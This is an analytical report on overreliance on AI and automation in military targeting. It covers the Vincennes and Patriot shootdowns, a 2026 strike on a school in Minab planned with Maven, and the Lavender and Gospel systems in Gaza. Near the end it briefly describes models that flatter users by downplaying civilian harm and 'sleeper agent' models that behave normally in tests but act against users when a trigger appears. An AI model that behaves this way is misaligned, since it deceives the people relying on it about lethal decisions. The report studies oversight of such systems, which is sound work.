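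The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in the ship's combat centre didn't show altitude, so to tell whether a contact was climbing, someone had to read a number off a small display, wait, and read it again. One petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the recorded data showed it climbing. Fogarty attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they have already accepted. Later analysts pointed to a possible mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number during the encounter, and the old number went to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

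Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The gun battle was still going on, the aircraft hadn't answered radio warnings, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, whose crew hadn't fired back. One of Rogers's officers suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain of USS Sides, a less advanced frigate nearby, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

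Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the case. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone, which suggests that the crew trusted the machine too little. P.W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) treats it as a case of too much trust, because nobody challenged the icon that marked the airliner as an assumed enemy.

Fogarty's findings don't fit either lesson well. The crew accepted one output, the military code, without checking which aircraft had sent it, and they misread or missed another. The investigation doesn't describe anyone who saw that the aircraft was climbing and dismissed the figure because a computer had produced it, so there is little evidence of algorithm aversion. Aegis did not recommend firing, and the crew's own report identified the aircraft as an F-14. The system had the correct information,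 but in a form that was hard for a frightened crew to interpret. The recommendations after the accident included finding a way to show on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending.

Parts of the official account remain in dispute. The Pentagon disciplined nobody and at first said the Vincennes was in international waters. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer at the time of the shootdown, acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Iran has never accepted that the shootdown was an innocent mistake.

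### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile, and fires interceptors. In automatic mode it can fire without further input from the crew. In semi-automatic mode the software makes recommendations that a person has to approve. The US Army designed this degree of automation for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have only seconds to deal with each incoming missile.

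On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so would have been heading for the battery's crew. The aircraft didn't respond to the battery's electronic identification request. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

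A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, which made them far too broad for the few that Iraq might have had. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring unit and lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

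On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, a headquarters told a battery to make its launchers ready but didn't order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the people involved had already handed over the decision without realising it, so they had no bad advice to accept or reject.

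Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot also acted on a machine's warning about a friendly system. His instruments indicated that a radar was targeting him, and he fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technical matters, published a summary of its own review in January 2005. It judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles because the batteries had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. It criticised the electronic identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years and which nobody had fixed. It also criticised the weak links between batteries and other forces. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control through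 different software, displays and training.

Its most useful point for anyone studying reliance is that friendly flights vastly outnumbered real targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period in which Patriots faced those nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the software had classified 99.9 percent of those sorties correctly (an invented rate) and mistaken the rest for missiles, it would still have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine correct ones. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five.

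The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early testing, to investigate why crews trusted the system so much. A senior air-defence general had complained of unwarranted faith in the technology and a lack of vigilance. Hawley identified two causes. First, designers had automated whatever they could without working out what the remaining human job required, much as Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Second, the Army trained crews in fixed drills and reassigned people before they could become expert, although overruling the software takes more expertise than operating it.

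He also wrote that the Army had known from prewar tests that the system misclassified tracks. A crew in 2003 would have needed that history to judge how far to trust a classification, since the screen did not show which ones were doubtful. The accidents therefore happened partly because what testers had learned did not reach the crews. Operator inattention does not fully explain them, especially in the Tornado case, where the crew were watching the screen closely and responded as the Army had trained them to.

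### Minab, 2026

The third case began with American databases that still listed the site of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, as military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school's building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the building from the compound and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

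*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what happened next, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. They could also have found the school on Google Maps or through its website.

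Officers had a standard way to catch such a mistake. They are expected to check old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer images or data from the agency responsible for satellite imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The article also says the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy a low priority, which may help explain why a record of a naval site went uncorrected for so long.

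Officials told Bloomberg that before the war, personnel entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The plan called for an overwhelming opening attack, and the officials said its pace left less time for additional checks.

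On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk missiles hit the school during lessons. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the mission also found that a second missile hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first hit the floor below. The missiles worked correctly, but the strike plan was based on a false description of the building. No one has shown that the software that helped to plan the strike malfunctioned.

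Death counts range from 156 to 182. The local prosecutor's final figure is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission also gives at least 156. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The highest count, from Iranian state media, is 168 children and 14 adults.

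### Whether people relied on Maven to catch the error

The officials Bloomberg cited described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Only the last concerns how people used AI. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it isn't clear why. If the officials are right, these users took the absence of a warning as evidence that someone or something had checked the record.

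A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing pointed to a fault in its software and that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weak intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Even if all of this is true, users could still have relied on Maven too much because they misunderstood what it does, a possibility that Palantir's statement does not address.

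The sources in Albergotti's March article for the news site Semafor blamed people, not AI, for the error. They argued that AI would probably have avoided it, because AI can take in more information than human reviewers and even a web search would have found the school. It was unclear whether any reviewer had asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. The sources were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and they spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before investigators had reported.

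The accounts from Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources addressed whether AI had picked the wrong building, while Bloomberg's described what people stopped doing because they had AI. People created the false record and failed to correct it for roughly a decade. Software then passed it on, and some of the people who should have questioned the record may have assumed that the software had already checked it.

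Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab, relaying the same CNN reporting, adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

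Some officials say users expected a warning from Maven, while others say commanders received warnings from a database and went ahead. Both accounts could be accurate if different people saw different screens. An alert might have appeared in the platform where specialists develop targets, then been lost when the record moved into Maven, so that a planner saw an entry with no warning. Or commanders might have decided to accept old records in general, without looking at this one. The published accounts don't show which happened. The remedy depends on the answer, because better software could keep alerts from being lost but wouldn't help if commanders had already decided to ignore them.

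The role of the language model inside Maven is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Oman Observer reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets. The two accounts may differ because of whether they count ranking and summarising entries from an existing list as suggesting targets. Officials examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, but they have not published their conclusions on that point.

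### The unpublished inquiry

Investigators quickly established the basic cause. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that Central Command officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated data. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. The general submitted findings in April, which have remained with Central Command since. In May Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

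O'Connor reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings by 26 November 2026. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff the report would be withheld until after the November elections. According to the same Bloomberg story, the report found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, which matches what officials had told Bloomberg in September. Both stories come from Bloomberg and may well rest on the same people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

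The quality of the investigation is also in dispute. Analysts usually review a notable strike in three stages, the last of which examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the last stage by early July and that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed and said that commanders who were still launching strikes could have used what the interviews revealed.

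In September the UN mission, working without access to the Pentagon's findings, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department doesn't consider the mission's report credible. The legal question depends on what the attackers could feasibly have checked, and believing that Maven had already checked the target would be a weak defence if nobody had a reason to believe it.

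The Pentagon published an edited version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks of the Vincennes shootdown. It contained enough data for critics to challenge its conclusions and for researchers to study how the crew had misread their displays. Nine months after Minab, by contrast, outsiders knew about the role of AI only from anonymous officials, some of whom may have had a reason to blame the software, the analysts or the commanders.

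### What changed in targeting

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

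These changes address the error directly. A program that compared the Minab record with Google Maps could have flagged a possible error within seconds, however busy the staff were. Maven also now does some of what users had wrongly expected of it, so they have more reason to rely on it.

Analysts may also rely on the software more than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target in a hundred has a dangerously old record, and that analysts who know they are the only safeguard catch 70 percent of these. Out of 10,000 targets, 30 old records get through. If the new software catches 80 percent and the analysts check as carefully as before, only six get through, assuming that the two miss records independently. If the analysts come to rely on the software's flags and catch just 10 percent of what it misses, 18 get through, and half the possible gain is lost. If the software caught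 only 60 percent, these less careful analysts would let through 36, more than before the software was improved. Nobody has published the real figures, and "some anomalies" is too vague to estimate them from.

The changes have limits even when people stay careful. Maven can't correct the military's official databases by itself, so a flagged error may remain in the original record and reappear in a later plan unless somebody corrects it there. Software that looks for contradictions also needs a second source that disagrees with the first. The Minab school was easy to find online, but a month-old clinic in a town with no internet connection wouldn't be.

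Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. The additions to Maven partly address this, but the military asked for them after the strike.

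### Omission, commission and aversion

Sorting the three cases by type of error shows how differently they went wrong.

| Case | Commission: acting on wrong output | Omission: not checking because no alert came | Aversion: rejecting good output out of distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The crew acted on a military code from another aircraft | No clear sign of this | The crew missed correct altitude data, but not from any known distrust |
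| Patriot | A crew fired at a Tornado that the software had classified as a missile | Not a factor, since the software raised a false alarm | None |
| Minab | Planners accepted a recommended target that rested on an old record | Some users expected Maven to flag old records, according to Bloomberg's officials | Commanders bypassed correct warnings to save time, according to CNN's sources |

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest commission error. The software gave wrong advice, and a person with the power to reject it accepted it within a minute. The F/A-18 shootdown doesn't fit the table if Scharre's account is right, because the Patriot crew never received a recommendation they could have rejected. Only the Tornado shootdown involved a decision about whether to believe the machine, although people often describe both as automation bias.

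Minab is the only case with good evidence of an omission error, the kind that the experiments with military personnel didn't test. Minab also shows that such errors are hard to prevent, because a stale record looks exactly like a fresh one. A Patriot crew knew they were deciding about a particular object, but a planner with hundreds of entries on a list may not notice that one of them needs a decision.

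None of the cases is a clear example of algorithm aversion. Correct information went unused on the Vincennes and, if CNN's sources are right, before the strike on Minab, but no one is reported to have rejected it because it came from a machine. The crew of the Vincennes apparently didn't take it in, while the commanders at Central Command understood the warnings and judged that checking would take too long. Training either group to trust computers more would probably not have helped.

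This absence is weak evidence of how common aversion is. When an officer distrusts a correct target recommendation, she usually declines to strike, and nobody investigates. The enemy unit escapes and may later kill soldiers in an attack that no one connects with her decision. Accidents caused by acting leave wreckage at a known place and time, so they will far outnumber accidents caused by inaction in a collection of famous accidents.

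In the two air-defence cases, unlike in the experiments with military personnel, the people judging the warning were themselves in danger. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery believed they had about a minute to live if the threat was real and they did nothing, and both fired.

### Why accidents don't give a failure rate

An accident investigation can show that a chain of events is possible and where a better design might have interrupted it. Investigators can't tell how often that chain occurs, because they start from the accidents. To estimate the rate, they would also need to know how many times people used the system and how many errors went unnoticed or did no harm.

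The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of those engagements killed allies. But two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. An operator deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire needs the first figure, while the second measures the risk to a pilot on an average flight. Even the second is uncertain, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur eventually.

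Finding overreliance in an accident doesn't prove that overreliance made it more likely. Suppose planners accepted Maven's entries without further checks for 90 percent of all targets. Investigators would then find unchecked entries behind about 90 percent of the mistaken strikes even if checking made no difference. To learn whether checking matters, they would have to compare mistaken strikes with correct ones, which they rarely investigate.

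Knowing the outcome also distorts how investigators see the evidence. In 2019 the analyst's note was one remark among a great many, most of which had no consequences, but it now looks like an obvious warning. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of old notes, including that one, without telling them which site the missiles later hit.

A random audit could estimate how often target records are wrong, which accident investigations can't do. The Pentagon could draw 300 targets at random from the roughly 13,000 that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the war, and have people with no part in the campaign check whether each record was up to date. Finding no serious errors would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, or 130 targets. If they found six, the best estimate would be 2 percent, or 260. They could also check whether the planners behind each bad record had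 looked at anything other than Maven. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and without such checks the military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

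## Reports from wartime use of AI targeting systems

Soldiers and officials have described routine AI-supported targeting in Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran, whereas accident investigations start from strikes that went wrong. The accounts from Gaza include how long officers spent on each target, but they come mostly from anonymous sources. American officials have given the number of targets in Iran but not how long it took to review them.

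### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Journalists have described two AI systems that the Israeli military used to find targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. For *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the rating system.

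Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Abraham reports that officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct, and that the army then approved wide use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. This estimate is not a count of people the army killed by mistake, because the list's length changed and the army didn't strike everyone on it.

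Officers did not have to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one officer says he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. He called the human role a "rubber stamp". Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list so that the military could strike them at home, often at night with their families present.

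The Israeli military rejected this account, stating that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The military said that its analysts use information management tools to gather and study intelligence from several sources. Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is therefore mostly about what Lavender does and how much independent work analysts do after consulting it.

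The Guardian published a similar report at the same time, but it drew on the same interviews, so the two reports are not independent. Fortune said it couldn't verify the claims. Officers who speak to journalists about a practice that troubles them may also differ from their colleagues. But these officers were describing unflattering conduct of their own.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published a separate investigation that focused more on Gospel. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, algorithms produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". A former military leader said that image recognition could do a week's work in 30 minutes by finding tiny changes in years of satellite pictures. This procedure includes more human review than the Lavender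 officers described, but The Jerusalem Post does not say how long the vetting takes. The investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, also found that senior officers had argued for years about whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened Israel's intelligence work.

### Too much trust, loose rules or too many targets

Twenty-second approvals look like automation bias, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites Lavender as an example of overreliance. The officers' accounts partly support that explanation. One officer, identified as B., said in an interview quoted by Common Dreams that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds", although officers had done fuller checks at first. Theories of complacency predict that checks will shrink with experience. An officer also gave Abraham a considered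 reason for trusting the software, though not necessarily a good one, when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

But much of the behaviour followed from the rules. An officer who did exactly what the army required could reject a target only if the person turned out to be a woman. If most of the people wrongly marked were men, the check would have caught few errors, however alert the officer was. Commanders also reportedly knew about the 10 percent error rate before they approved the list, so they had accepted those errors in advance rather than overlooking them, as a person with automation bias would.

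Other rules determined how many bystanders an attack could kill. Abraham described an "extremely permissive" bombing policy to Democracy Now!. Under such a policy, correctly identifying a militant does not protect the family in the next room. In a follow-up article for +972, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Goodfriend (2024) cited experts who held Israel's senior commanders and global technology companies responsible.

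The officers also told Abraham that they spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most people on it were so unimportant. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each takes about 6,170 hours, which 20 officers working eight-hour days could finish in 39 days. The army could have assigned more officers, waited longer or struck fewer people. The officers had no time for review only because commanders wanted to get through the list quickly with the staff they had.

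The rules therefore explain more of the Gaza accounts than the other two causes, though all three worked together. The sample check gave commanders a reason to trust the software, and that trust led to a looser rule, which let officers approve a long list quickly. Training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little while the rule stayed in place.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, ten times as many as they could process before they had Maven, according to Just Security. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn court declaration that American forces had fired over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli forces over 40 days, a pace it called "near unprecedented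 in modern conflict".

If the first two figures count the same strikes, then after the first day the pace fell to about 330 targets a day. That is close to the campaign's average of about 340, which suggests a burst at the start and then a fairly steady pace.

None of these numbers shows how long anyone spent on a target. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Fifty people who spent two eight-hour days on the same list before the war would have 48 minutes for each. Much of the review probably took place beforehand, for fixed sites already on the military's standing lists. Rushed review is a greater concern for targets that appeared during the campaign, but the published totals don't separate them from sites already listed.

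Just Security also cautions that the pace doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that Admiral Cooper confirmed Central Command's forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", which the military said help to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Besides the cut from days to seconds, Stanley told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He was presumably measuring two different things. Either gain could come from processing data faster without changing human review, or from cutting the review.

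Officials haven't settled whether Claude proposed targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The court declaration concerned another model, xAI's Grok, which had contributed to "workflows" in Maven. That word could cover anything from formatting a report to recommending a strike. When Senator Mark Kelly asked at a hearing whether AI was assisting targeting decisions, Major General Steven Marks said he couldn't go into depth in open session about one of the drones involved, according to the exchange published by Capitol Releases. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask about AI's part in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal judgements.

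The public has no recent accuracy figure to compare with the counts. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate was only 30 percent. The software has had years of development since, so those results are a poor guide to its performance over Iran.

### What witnesses told Congress in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the witnesses were concerned that AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene. Their warning therefore covered decision-support systems as well as weapons that can select and attack targets themselves.

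This was apparently the hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had already called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The Carnegie witness, Steven Feldstein, had argued in May in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026) that the scale of AI-enabled warfare in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians.

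The witnesses' central point is sound, because an officer can approve a target without examining it. But it concerns what approval can achieve and includes no data on how officers behaved over Iran. The commission also placed Abraham's article on Lavender in the hearing record, so the hearing's evidence is not fully independent of the Gaza reports.

Just Security asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs for approval to work as a safeguard. An officer who has ten minutes but sees only the software's summary may do no better than one who has 20 seconds. An officer with the raw intelligence and plenty of time may still approve everything if refusing would harm her career.

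### More lawful targets

In a May 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky argues that the effects of decision support depend on how many lawful targets it makes available, as well as on how people respond to its recommendations. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them. Once software removes the practical limit on finding targets, destruction can grow even if every strike is lawful and every reviewer is careful.

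Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024) that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI-based Targeting Directorate produced 100 in a single day during the 2021 fighting. He said the military attacked half of them, which is about as many as it had previously found in a year. At 100 targets a day, even a 2 percent error rate would produce six wrong targets in three days, more than a 10 percent error rate would have produced in a year at the old pace.

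Shereshevsky describes this part of his argument as theory, though the Washington Post's reporting gives it some support. Two people familiar with the campaign said that Gospel quickly refilled the target bank, which let the bombing continue without a break. This implies that a shortage of targets would have slowed the bombing. But an army short of targets might instead have lowered its standards and kept bombing, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without such software.

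### Why Gaza doesn't match the experiments

The Gaza accounts appear to contradict Shereshevsky's own experiments with Gross and Shandler, in which Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from AI. This may be partly because the experiments measured whether people preferred a human or a machine as the source, while the Lavender officers had a list from the machine and instructions to use it. An officer who preferred a human analyst's report could still approve the machine's target in 20 seconds.

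Wartime conditions such as fatigue and repetition may also have changed how people responded. A person at the end of a night shift has less energy to question a recommendation than a volunteer in a short study. An officer who approves dozens of targets a day gets used to approving them, while someone making a few unfamiliar choices may consider each one afresh.

An officer told Abraham that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets, and that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores. Participants in experiments don't face this pressure from commanders when they reject a strike.

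Finally, people in a study know that researchers will read their answers, so some may show more concern for civilians than they would at work. Officers in a war are also observed, but the observer may be a commander who counts approvals, which could make the officers less careful.

Nobody appears to have tested these four explanations against one another, though they require different remedies. Rest helps a tired officer, for example, but doesn't reduce a commander's demand for targets.

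### Records that could decide

Targeting software could log which evidence a reviewer looked at, whether she approved or rejected the target, how many other targets were waiting and which rules applied that day, as well as how long each approval took. The explanations predict different patterns in such a log.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Too much trust in the machine | Reviews are short even when few targets are waiting, and lengthen after the software makes a known error |
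| Permissive rules | Review times drop on every shift as soon as a rule changes |
| Too many targets | Reviews lengthen whenever the queue is short |
| Fatigue | Reviewers miss more errors late in a shift and fewer after a rest |
| Repetition | Reviews shorten during a run of similar targets and lengthen when the type changes |
| Command pressure | Rejections fall after a demand for more targets, even if the targets are no better |
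| Being observed | Reviewers take longer when they know that someone will audit their decisions |

Override rates are easy to misread without knowing how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong about one target in ten, as the officers reported of Lavender, and reviewers reject only one in a hundred, at least nine out of ten errors get through. If it is wrong about one target in a hundred, the same rejection rate could mean that reviewers caught every error, or that they rejected only correct targets and approved all the wrong ones. To tell which, auditors would have to establish which targets were wrong.

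Review times are also limited as evidence of how carefully someone checked a target. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in open desert, but not to judge from someone's phone records whether he is a militant. A reviewer can also leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, so the log should record which items she opened. Some reviewers will behave differently once they know about the log, so existing records from Gaza or Iran would be more revealing than new ones, provided the people who made them didn't expect anyone to study them.

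It isn't clear that such records exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it couldn't determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Several senators proposed better record-keeping in 2026, including Kelly, whose bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Kirsten Gillibrand, whose bill would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses. But Just Security found that few of the bills specifically require anyone to monitor failures in how people and machines work together, such as overreliance. A log of only technical faults would omit a case in which an officer approved a wrong target in 20 seconds while the software was working normally.

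## What training, design and rules have been shown to do

A complete log of how officers approve targets would show where checking fails, but to improve checking, an armed force can change its training, the design of the software or the rules for using it. Researchers have tested several kinds of training and design, mostly in short sessions with civilians. There is much less evidence on the effects of rules.

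### Training people to expect errors

The simplest training is a one-minute warning that the software makes mistakes. But the warning doesn't identify which mistakes to look for, and an analyst may trust the software anyway after seeing three weeks of good labels. Letting trainees experience the failures should work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

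Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An armed force can counteract this effect by having the software sometimes perform badly in training, without making the software it uses in operations less dependable.

Seeing too many errors in training could make people trust the software too little. An analyst who trains with software that fails half the time may ignore good advice for months when working with software that fails once in a hundred times. Instructors would do better to show each kind of failure in the conditions where it occurs, such as when people are under trees at dusk, and to teach the true error rate.

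Training can't teach operators to spot every failure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn of sycophancy, in which a model gives answers that please its users, for example by playing down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer can learn to question a conveniently low estimate. They also describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with to behave normally in tests but work against their users when a particular trigger appears. No operator could see such a trigger, so the people who build and test the model have to guard against it.

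### What the West Point result says about teaching

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits training for the cadets' low rate of automation bias. But the study did not test this by giving AI lessons to some cadets and not others. The cadets also differed from the civilians in several other ways that could explain part of the difference in automation bias between the two groups.

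The cadets' attitudes are equally hard to interpret. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. Cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than civilians were. West Point tries to teach this mixture of interest and caution, but the cadets also answered three years later than the civilians, which may explain some of the difference.

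Michael Horowitz, who helped run the study, told Defense One that training against automation bias "could be effective", but that cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. West Point could test its teaching with little extra work, because the researchers recruited from a course that every cadet takes. Instructors could give half the class a lesson on automation bias before the aircraft task and give the other half the same lesson afterwards. They would need about 550 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 8 percent to 4 percent in how often cadets accept wrong advice. With 118 cadets in each group, each cadet would need to see about five wrong recommendations, or somewhat more because one cadet's answers tend to be alike.

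Courses are expanding before such a test has been done. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum that covers the technology's limitations as well as its uses. Augier and Porchia warn in *AI in Military Education* that officers who rely on AI for analysis and planning get less experience of ambiguous problems. A course on AI could have the same effect if students use a chatbot to complete its assignments.

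### Making advice easier to question

Software can show a confidence level for each answer, and people can respond to such cues, as the West Point cadets did when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested. This helps only if the cue is accurate. About nine in ten of the labels that software marks as 90 percent certain should be right, both on the test data and in the current war and season.

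A confidence score doesn't help people notice a mortar that the system hasn't marked with a box. It might not have helped at Minab either, where the old record looked sound unless someone compared it with another source.

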